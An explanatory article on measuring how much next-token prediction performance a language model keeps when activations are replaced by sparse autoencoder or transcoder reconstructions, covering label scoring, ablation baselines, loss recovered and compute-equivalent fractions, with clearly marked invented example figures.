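# How much performance a language model keeps when it runs only on labeled dictionary latents

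## What does it mean to run a language model on labeled latents only?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard for people to interpret directly. A sparse dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned set. People or other language models can give many latents a short description, or label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Running a model on labeled latents only means deleting everything else at one point in the network, letting the remaining layers continue with what is left, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. The OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of the test as finding out how much performance a model loses when it has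 only the parts that people can interpret.

### Prediction, loss and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of whichever token actually comes next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token:

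$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Loss calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 3 nats per token, the model gives the true token a probability of about 5% ($e^{-3}$) on average, using the geometric mean. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured a loss of 3.19 nats per token for Pythia 160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters, on their sample of text.

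Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h}\text{attn}_h(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

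The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities. Layers pass information to later layers as vectors, so a researcher can replace the vector at a chosen site with another of the same length. The site is usually the residual stream between two layers or the output of a single MLP.

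The neurons of an MLP are awkward units for describing what such a vector contains, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in contexts with nothing obvious in common. Dictionaries are an attempt to find better units.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to compress an activation into a few active latents and then rebuild it. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

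$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and multiplying by it gives every latent a raw value. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The resulting vector $z$ contains the latents' activations on that token. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, which is the direction that latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder computes $\hat{x}$ by scaling each column by its latent's activation, summing the results, and adding a constant bias vector $b$. Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The dictionary has many more latents than $x$ has numbers. For example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, and one of the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues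 trained on it has 131,072 latents. Other designs replace TopK with a function that zeroes negative values and add a penalty on the total activation, but the decoder's sum has the same form.

A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \;\approx\; \text{MLP}(x)$$

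The choice between an autoencoder and a transcoder affects what a test deletes. An autoencoder on the MLP's output only re-expresses what the original layer computes, while a transcoder replaces the layer's computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a linear map from input to output, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, to the transcoder, which lowers the reconstruction error. This skip term is not a latent and has no label, so a strict accounting has to list it separately.

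Neither kind of dictionary is a unique list of what the model contains. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that around half of all latent activity in late layers came from latents that closely match a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents varied more between training runs. A measurement made with one dictionary therefore depends on that dictionary as well as on the model.

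### How a latent gets a label

Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In the transcoder comparison, Paulo and colleagues used it to record each latent's activations over 10 million tokens and pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, received these passages with the active tokens highlighted and wrote a short description of what they had in common. The passages came from all ten levels because labels written only from the strongest examples tend to miss the weaker ones.

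A score then measures whether the label predicts activations in text that the explainer did not get. Three scores are common:

- In detection, a scorer model reads the label and some passages and picks out the passages in which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes.
- In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values.

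Some of these tests are much harder than others. For skip transcoders on Pythia 160M with 32 active latents per token, the labels averaged 81% on detection, where guessing gives 50%, but only 0.47 on simulation. A label can help identify the passages where a latent is active even if it poorly predicts how active the latent is on each word.

The scores also depend on how they are computed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the labels together moved scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For three of the four scores they tested, the ten best latents on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. A cut-off such as "all latents scoring above 0.8" can therefore admit different latents from one scoring run to the next. In *Scoring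 Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a separate problem in fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Passages where the latent was inactive had more marked tokens than the others. Chen tested a rule that classified passages by their number of marks, using the known count for inactive passages and ignoring the label. It got 96.9% balanced accuracy on GPT-2 small, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the scoring. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence about the label, though Chen does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong.

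Even a sound label only describes when a latent is active, not whether the model depends on it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some weights frozen at random values, and the frozen versions' latents scored nearly as well. This is a good reason to measure loss as well as count labels.

### Why some latents have no usable label

Some latents are almost never active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that roughly 65% of the latents in a dictionary of about 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The explainer has no examples to work from for such a latent, but deleting it does not affect the model's performance on text where it is inactive.

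Dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens, are a bigger concern. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many have identifiable functions, such as tracking the position in a sentence or regulating how spread out the model's predictions are. Their activation patterns rarely suggest a topic, and some appear to follow whatever the current text is about, so no fixed phrase would describe them. A test that deletes unlabeled latents may therefore remove these latents on a large share of tokens.

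Other latents make sense only through their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues came across one that leads the model to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. Others may be recognizable but hard to put into words. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used no labels and tried to identify the one passage out of five in which a latent was inactive. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and their accuracy fell below 30% for only about one in seven of the 56 latents they tried.

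The number of latents that count as unlabeled depends heavily on how strict the test is. Dunefsky and colleagues manually examined the strongest examples for 50 transcoder latents from Pythia 410M and judged 41 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. This test is lenient because the strongest examples are usually the clearest.

### Four parts and four runs

Once there is a rule for which latents count as labeled, any activation splits into four parts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation as a bias, a weighted sum of latent directions, and an error term. Dividing their sum into a labeled set $L$ and an unlabeled set $U$ gives

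$$x \;=\; b \;+\; \sum_{i\in L} z_i\,d_i \;+\; \sum_{i\in U} z_i\,d_i \;+\; \varepsilon(x)$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the reconstruction misses, so the equation holds exactly, however bad the dictionary. Marks and colleagues treat the error term as part of the model's computation, because later layers receive it along with everything else. For a transcoder, the left-hand side is the output of the MLP.

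The test is to run the same text through the model several times with fewer of these parts in place. The table defines four runs and gives a loss for each. The losses are invented for illustration.

| Run | What the later layers receive at the site | Question | Invented loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | All four parts | How well does the model predict normally? | 3.00 |
| Spliced | Bias, labeled latents, unlabeled latents | How much depends on what the dictionary misses? | 3.12 |
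| Labeled-only | Bias, labeled latents | How much depends on latents without a usable label? | 3.30 |
| Simulated | Bias, labeled latents with activations predicted from their labels | How much do the labels leave out? | 3.60 |

In the invented example, dropping the error term raises the loss by 0.12 nats, dropping the unlabeled latents adds 0.18, and replacing true activations with predicted ones adds 0.30. Together, these changes lower the typical probability of the correct token from about 5% to 2.7%. Researchers may express such an increase as loss recovered, which is a share of the gap in loss between the original model and one with the whole activation deleted. They may also express it as a compute-equivalent fraction, which is the share of the original training compute that would give an ordinary model the same loss.

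A latent counts as labeled if it has a description that passed some test. The labeled-only run uses these labels only to choose which latents to keep. The encoder still computes the exact activation of each remaining latent, and the wording of the descriptions doesn't affect the calculation. If someone swapped the descriptions around but kept the same set of latents, the loss would still be 3.30.

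In the simulated run, the descriptions replace the encoder. In their rewriting experiment, Paulo and Belrose gave a language model the label and the text and had it rate from zero to ten how active the latent should be on the last token. They adjusted the ratings to match the latent's usual range, and the decoder turned them into a vector. "Labeled" now means that the description is good enough to replace the measurement. This standard is much harder to meet, mainly because so many latents should be inactive. Their transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on any token. If every label wrongly predicted activity on just 1% of the tokens where its latent is inactive, more than 300 latents would be turned on by mistake on each token, on average. Even in this run, the model is not written entirely in words, since the directions $d_i$ remain learned numbers and every other layer is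 unchanged.

How much each part adds to the loss also depends on the order of removal. Suppose that in the invented example we delete the unlabeled latents first and keep the error term, and the loss rises to 3.08. Removing the error term next must bring it to 3.30, because the later layers then receive exactly the same vector as in the labeled-only run. In this order, removing the unlabeled latents adds 0.08 nats instead of 0.18, and removing the error term adds 0.22 instead of 0.12. This can happen when the two parts carry overlapping information, so that either one partly makes up for the other's absence. Only the combined increase of 0.30 is the same in both orders. The effect of simulating latents likewise depends on what else has been changed. Paulo and Belrose simulated only some of the latents and left the others at their true activations, so the increase they measured is not the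 step from 3.30 to 3.60 in the table.

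## How is the loss measured, and against what baseline?

Measuring the losses in the invented example (3.00, 3.12, 3.30 and 3.60 nats) requires little more than running the model four times on the same text. Calculating the percentage of performance kept is harder because it requires a second reference point, the loss of the model with the activation removed altogether. Researchers remove the activation in several ways, and the resulting percentages can differ widely.

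### The splicing procedure

The tester first picks a site and some held-out text, meaning text that played no part in training the dictionary. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Run the untouched model on the text, recording the loss and the full set of next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run the model again as far as the site, and replace each activation $x$ with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In a labeled-only run, the tester sets the unlabeled latents to zero before decoding.
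3. Let the remaining layers run on $\hat{x}$ with their weights unchanged.
4. Record the new loss and probabilities, and compare them with those from step 1.

The model is not trained to adapt to the change. The replacement also happens at every position, and attention heads in later layers read from earlier positions, so an error at one token can affect predictions many tokens later.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write $\text{CE}(\phi)$ for the average loss when some function $\phi$ acts on the activation at the site. The untouched model has $\phi(x)=x$ and the spliced model has $\phi(x)=\hat{x}$. The extra loss is the difference:

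$$\text{extra loss} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)$$

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the same quantity the splice cost.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next. Suppose the untouched model gives the true token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%. If splicing swaps the probabilities of the second and third tokens, the cross-entropy stays at 0.69 nats even though the model's predictions have changed.

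The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. With $p$ for the untouched model's probabilities, $q$ for the spliced model's, and $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The swap above gives a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different tokens cannot cancel. With cross-entropy they can, so a splice that makes some tokens harder to predict and others easier can have an extra loss of zero. The two measures agree on average when the text is sampled from the untouched model, but they can differ on text that people wrote.

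The choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence depends on the question. Cross-entropy measures how well the degraded model predicts text, so it can be compared across language models. KL divergence measures how closely the degraded model's predictions match the original's. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports both as scores, where 0 is the result with the activation set to zero and 1 is the result with a perfect reconstruction.

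*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains dictionaries directly on KL divergence, but notes that the spliced model might match the original model's outputs through importantly different computations in the later layers. The paper therefore also tests a version of training that penalizes differences in those layers' activations.

### Why reconstruction error does not settle the matter

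Later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a small error in a sensitive direction can hurt performance more than a large error elsewhere. Measuring the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ takes less compute because it skips the later layers, but it doesn't account for these differences in sensitivity.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports cases in Pythia-70M where a smaller reconstruction error came with a higher loss. The model's normal loss was 3.44 nats. At layer 1, one dictionary design left an error 57% as long as the activation, and the loss rose to about 4.9. At layer 5, the last layer, the same design left an error of only 38%, but the loss rose to about 10.6, which was worse than setting the activation to zero. Layers differ in many ways, so a comparison within layer 5 is stronger evidence. A less compressed version of the design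 had a larger error at that layer, 43%, but a lower loss, about 9.6.

Another common measure, the share of variance explained, can be misleading for a different reason. In the middle layers of many models, a few very large values put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B, where this direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions.

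A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

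### Loss recovered

Loss recovered places the spliced model on a scale between the untouched model and one with the activation ablated:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{untouched}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{extra loss}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}$$

A score of 100% means the loss has not changed, and 0% means the reconstruction is no better than the ablation. Scores can be negative, as at layer 5 of Pythia-70M. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the usual protocol as three forward passes, one each with original, reconstructed and zeroed activations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also uses zero ablation as the baseline.

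The percentage depends heavily on $L_{\text{ablated}}$. Suppose that in the invented example zero ablation gives a loss of 9.67 nats and mean ablation gives 7.00. The gap to the untouched model is then 6.67 nats in one case and 4.00 in the other:

| Run | Loss (nats per token) | Recovered, zero-ablation baseline | Recovered, mean-ablation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced | 3.12 | 98.2% | 97.0% |
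| Labeled-only | 3.30 | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| Simulated | 3.60 | 91.0% | 85.0% |

The degraded models are the same in both columns, but changing the baseline raises the simulated run's shortfall from 9% to 15%. The 98.2% in the first row matches a figure Gao and colleagues reported for a GPT-4 dictionary, also with zero ablation.

### Four ways to ablate an activation

**Zero ablation** is simple, but it can give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, and the resulting loss may be much higher than that of uniform guessing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a loss of 30.4 nats after zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, compared with 2.5 for the untouched model. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.5 nats. With zero ablation as the baseline, a splice that reduced Gemma to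 uniform guessing would still count as recovering 64% of the loss.

**Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average instead of zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it better justified, partly because as a dictionary uses fewer latents, its output approaches a constant, and the constant with the smallest squared error is the mean. A dictionary that always outputs the mean carries no information about the text, so it should score 0%. It does with a mean-ablation baseline, but zero ablation gives it a positive score.

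When a component is replaced with its mean, the loss also depends on which mean is used. Delisle and Tan changed only the component of the residual stream along its direction of greatest variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing that component with its overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. Replacing it with the average for the same position in the sequence left the loss at 2.60, probably because Llama's enormous values occur mainly at the first token, which makes a single average wrong at nearly every position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss was 8.44 nats with the overall average and 4.44 with the per-position average.

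**Resample ablation** inserts the activation from a different, randomly chosen text. The vector is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong passage.

**Optimal ablation** replaces an activation with the constant vector that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, justify this by distinguishing two effects of the replacement. Deletion removes information the model would have used. Spoofing adds false information, which may make the model treat the text as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the activation contributed, so the best baseline is the one with the least spoofing.

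Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the text can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, averages the loss over many replacement vectors, and that average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. In practice, they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

In their test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences with the correct person's name. They ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time and measured loss against the model's own predictions. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. These ratios come from a narrow task and from single components, so they cannot be applied to the residual stream. But the ratios suggest that much of the damage from the usual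 baselines is spoofing, which makes the gap in the denominator too wide and the recovered percentage too high.

### Why high percentages come cheaply

Even the strictest of the four baselines is a very weak language model. At a residual-stream site, later layers get all their information about the text through the activation, so if every position holds the same constant, the predictions cannot depend on the text. At best, the model can predict each token according to its overall frequency.

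An n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, already closes most of the gap in loss between an untrained network and a strong language model. The trigram model in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023), for instance, takes a weighted average of how often a word follows the previous two words, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs overall.

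An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens guesses almost uniformly, so its loss is about 10.8 nats. Suppose the full model in the invented example has a loss of 3 nats and an n-gram model has a loss of 5. The n-gram model has then closed 74% of the gap between the untrained model and the full model. If splicing raised the full model's loss to 5 nats too, the loss recovered would be 70% with the zero-ablation baseline and 50% with the mean-ablation baseline.

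A large difference in ability may change the percentage of loss recovered by only a few points, because much of what separates a strong model from a mediocre one lies in the last nat or so of loss. Even if an n-gram model, which is a table of phrase counts, recovered 70% of the loss, it would not have 70% of a transformer's abilities. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* notes that transformers greatly outperform n-gram models because they scale and can use connections between distant parts of a text.

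Loss recovered was mainly meant for comparing dictionaries, and it works for that. At a fixed site, with the same text and baseline, the loss with the site ablated and the loss of the untouched model are constants. The percentage is therefore a linear function of the extra loss, and a higher percentage always means a lower extra loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that switching to mean ablation or raw loss would relabel the vertical axis of their graphs without changing which dictionary performed better.

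This supports the ranking, but not reading 95% as "95% of the model". The ranking also covers only one quality. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries did worse than TopK dictionaries on the trade-off between loss recovered and the number of active latents, but better on several tests of whether latents isolate particular concepts. They regard a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient.

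### Choices that change the result

The same extra loss can give very different percentages of loss recovered at different sites in a model. In Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a normal loss of 1.970 nats. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 16 raised it to 11.682, while zeroing the output of that layer's MLP raised it only to 2.010. An extra loss of 0.02 nats would count as 99.8% recovered in the residual stream and about 50% at the MLP.

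Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw increase in loss, which is comparable across sites in the same model. But a small increase can mean either that the dictionary is accurate or that the site is unimportant, so readers also need the loss with the site ablated. For example, an increase of 0.02 nats is substantial if deleting the entire MLP output adds only 0.04.

Short test passages may make a dictionary look better than long ones would, because activations near the start of a passage are easier to reconstruct. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that reconstruction error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens in dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. In the residual stream it kept rising and then leveled off, while at the MLP it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The extra loss was noisier but also seemed slightly lower for the first few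 tokens.

Including or excluding the first token can also matter, depending on the model. *Gemma Scope* leaves special tokens out of these measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% after the same exclusion.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues recorded more than 100% loss recovered at one attention site in layer 27 of Gemma-7B, which they traced to a mismatch between their evaluation text and Gemma's training data. On their text, replacing the activation with its mean lowered the loss, so a reconstruction could give a lower loss than the original by discarding information. A small extra loss on unfamiliar text may likewise combine real damage with an accidental improvement, both of which KL divergence would register as changes.

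**Number of layers.** Replacing several layers at once is a different experiment from replacing each in turn. The second dictionary then receives activations that the first has already distorted, although it usually learned from clean ones. *ReSAE* (2026) introduces a measure called overinteraction, which compares the extra loss from replacing a set of layers $S$ together with the sum of the extra losses from replacing each layer alone. As a difference, this is

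$$\text{overinteraction} = \big[\text{CE}(S)-\text{CE}(\varnothing)\big] - \sum_{\ell\in S}\big[\text{CE}(\{\ell\})-\text{CE}(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that no layer is replaced. A positive value means that the errors compound, and a negative value means that they overlap. Without this measurement, nobody can multiply a single-layer extra loss by the number of layers to estimate the cost of running the whole model on dictionary latents.

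## How is extra loss converted into a smaller training budget?

Loss recovered compares a spliced model with one that runs without the activation, and almost any working language model scores well against that baseline. A stricter test compares the spliced model with ordinary models trained with less compute, meaning fewer total arithmetic operations during training. If splicing raises a model's loss to the level an ordinary model reaches with a tenth of the compute, the compute-equivalent fraction is 10%. The conversion usually relies on a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts a model's loss from its training compute.

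### Where the idea came from

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed grading explanations by training compute in an August 2023 comment on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He was describing what very ambitious success at reverse-engineering a model would look like. Researchers would split the model into parts, pick one at random, and almost always understand it well enough to account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training had applied to it. Greenblatt wrote that this roughly means they could build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation would be at least 100 million words long.

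The random choice mattered because Greenblatt thought researchers were picking the parts that were easiest to explain, and that even these explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models. One example was the work on curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved edges. Greenblatt estimated that this work explained about 50% of the loss but probably well under 10% of the bits, because each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last.

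In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue published that December, Greenblatt made the proposal more specific by suggesting finding where an explanation's absolute loss falls on a scaling curve. Buck Shlegeris, another participant, said the problem with loss recovered is that GPT-2 small already gets most of the way from mean ablation to GPT-4. Neel Nanda asked about measuring the share of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the same metric, so people would still have to decide how high a score is good enough. Greenblatt roughly estimated that GPT-4 would drop to the level of GPT-3.5 if an explanation recovered less than 98% of the loss, measured against a baseline that predicts from the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs.

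*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests, among other projects, measuring the training compute explained for randomly chosen components of a sparse autoencoder. The explanations could take a lot of effort to produce, but they had to be in English.

Leo Gao of OpenAI suggested a similar measure in April 2024, in a comment on the forum post announcing *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported loss recovered relative to a zero-ablation baseline. Gao doubted that recovering 90% by this measure meant much, since GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss while explaining only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Gao thought an "equivalent compute efficiency hit" would be a more natural measure.

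Two of the paper's authors replied. Nanda agreed that zero ablation was a poor baseline and liked the idea of a compute measure, but warned that getting precise enough scaling laws is a pain. Arthur Conmy spelled out what the measure would be: how much less compute it would take to train a different model with the same loss as the spliced one. Conmy then raised two objections:

- The measure is expensive, because it requires facts about smaller language models as well as the autoencoder.
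- It transfers poorly between sites, because splicing an attention layer usually affects the loss less than splicing an MLP, and splicing the residual stream affects it most.

Gao responded that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the big one, and that many model series already include them. Gao also thought the problem with sites would affect any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy then withdrew the objection about sites, since a compute figure can be rescaled for each site, but kept the one about smaller models.

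Greenblatt wanted to know how good a model people could build from what they understand. But Gao's measure applies to an autoencoder's reconstruction, which can score well even if nobody understands any of the latents.

### From extra loss to a fraction of compute

A common form of scaling law is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with it. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is available, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss. It shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent $a$ determines how quickly.

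Suppose the original model used compute $C_0$. Its reducible loss is

$$R = L(C_0) - E = A\,C_0^{-a}$$

Splicing adds an extra loss $D$. To find the compute $C'$ at which an ordinary model would have the same total loss, set the two losses equal and subtract $E$ from both sides:

$$A\,C'^{-a} = R + D$$

Dividing by the equation for $R$ removes the constant $A$:

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C_0}\right)^{-a} = 1 + \frac{D}{R}$$

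The compute-equivalent fraction is therefore

$$f = \frac{C'}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{D}{R}\right)^{-1/a}$$

This formula depends on how much reducible loss ordinary models have left at full compute and how quickly that loss shrinks as compute grows. It does not include the ablated model's loss, so the choice between zero and mean ablation no longer matters.

In the invented example, the untouched model has a loss of 3.00 nats. Suppose 2.70 nats of this are irreducible, so $R = 0.30$, and that $a = 0.15$. For the spliced run, $D/R$ is $0.12/0.30 = 0.4$, and $1.4^{-1/0.15}$ is about 0.11. The table shows all three runs.

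| Run | Extra loss (nats per token) | Loss recovered, zero-ablation baseline | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced | 0.12 | 98.2% | 11% |
| Labeled-only | 0.30 | 95.5% | 1% |
| Simulated | 0.60 | 91.0% | 0.07% |

The two percentages differ so much because, at this end of the curve, even large changes in compute change the loss very little. Halving the invented model's training budget raises its loss by only 0.033 nats. The next two halvings add 0.036 and 0.040 nats, so an extra loss of 0.12 nats corresponds to a little more than three halvings, and an extra loss of 0.60 nats corresponds to more than ten.

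Greenblatt's 90% standard is strict under this formula. The invented model keeps 90% of its training compute only if its loss rises by no more than about 0.005 nats. That means recovering 99.9% of the loss with either the zero-ablation or the mean-ablation baseline, which is in line with Greenblatt's expectation of well above 99%.

### How much the result depends on the curve

The exponent $a$ has a large effect on the result. The next table keeps $R$ at 0.30 and changes only the exponent.

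| Extra loss (nats per token) | $a = 0.10$ | $a = 0.15$ | $a = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.002% | 0.07% | 0.4% |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest for the spliced run and about 240 times for the simulated run.

The result also depends on the irreducible loss. Nobody can measure this loss directly, so researchers estimate it by extending the curve to unlimited compute. If the invented model's irreducible loss were 2.80 instead of 2.70, $R$ would be 0.20 and the spliced run would keep 4% of the compute instead of 11%. If it were 2.60, the run would keep 17%.

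In practice these errors partly cancel, at least for small extra losses. A fit has to match the measured losses of real models, so a curve with a smaller exponent usually comes with a lower irreducible loss. What the data fix best is the slope of the curve near the original model, which is proportional to the product $aR$. Three curves with the same slope illustrate this:

| Curve | Spliced (0.12 nats) | Labeled-only (0.30 nats) | Simulated (0.60 nats) |
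|---|---|---|---|
| $R = 0.45$, $a = 0.10$ | 9% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| $R = 0.30$, $a = 0.15$ | 11% | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| $R = 0.225$, $a = 0.20$ | 12% | 1.4% | 0.15% |

The curves give nearly the same estimate for the spliced run, but for the simulated run the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest. A compute-equivalent fraction of around 10% can therefore be fairly reliable if the researchers have trained models with somewhat less compute than the original. A fraction of 0.07% corresponds to a model trained with about 1/1,500 of the original's compute. Training a few models near that size takes little compute and would be better than relying on a curve fitted to much larger ones.

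The conversion also magnifies errors in the extra loss itself. With $R = 0.30$ and $a = 0.15$, an extra loss of 0.10 nats converts to 15% of the original training budget, and an extra loss of 0.14 nats converts to 8%. A difference of 0.04 nats could easily come from the choice of evaluation text. Losses per token are comparable only if the reference models and the spliced model are tested on the same text, in passages of the same length and with the same tokenizer.

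### Comparing models and sites

A dictionary for a small model can get a much higher compute-equivalent fraction than a dictionary for a large one, even if both add the same number of nats to the loss. On the invented curve, a smaller model trained with a thousandth of the compute has a reducible loss of about 0.85 nats instead of 0.30. An extra 0.12 nats is a smaller part of that loss, so the compute-equivalent fraction is 41% instead of 11%. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses this effect, in which a given share of the loss corresponds to a larger share of the compute lower on the scaling curve.

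Conmy's point about sites also affects how to interpret compute-equivalent fractions. In Pythia-2.8B, zeroing the output of the layer-16 MLP raised the loss by only 0.04 nats. If an MLP in the invented model mattered equally little, deleting its output would still leave a compute-equivalent fraction of 43%. A dictionary that halved the damage, to 0.02 nats, would get 65%. Most of the gap between that 65% and the spliced run's 11% would be due to how little the MLP matters.

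Rescaling would deal with this by scoring the ablated model 0% and the untouched model 100%. On a linear scale, the MLP dictionary would then score about 39%, because 65% is 39% of the way from 43% to 100%. On a scale that counts halvings of compute, it would score about 48%. Either score would again depend on the ablated model, and therefore on whether the ablation is zero, mean or optimal. Reporting the compute-equivalent fractions of both the ablated and spliced models avoids having to choose a scale.

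### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI published the best-known figure of this kind about six weeks after the exchange between Gao and Conmy. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, because they wanted a layer late enough that they expected it to have many features, but not so late that it specializes in predicting the next token. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss rose to a level corresponding to 10% of the compute used in GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

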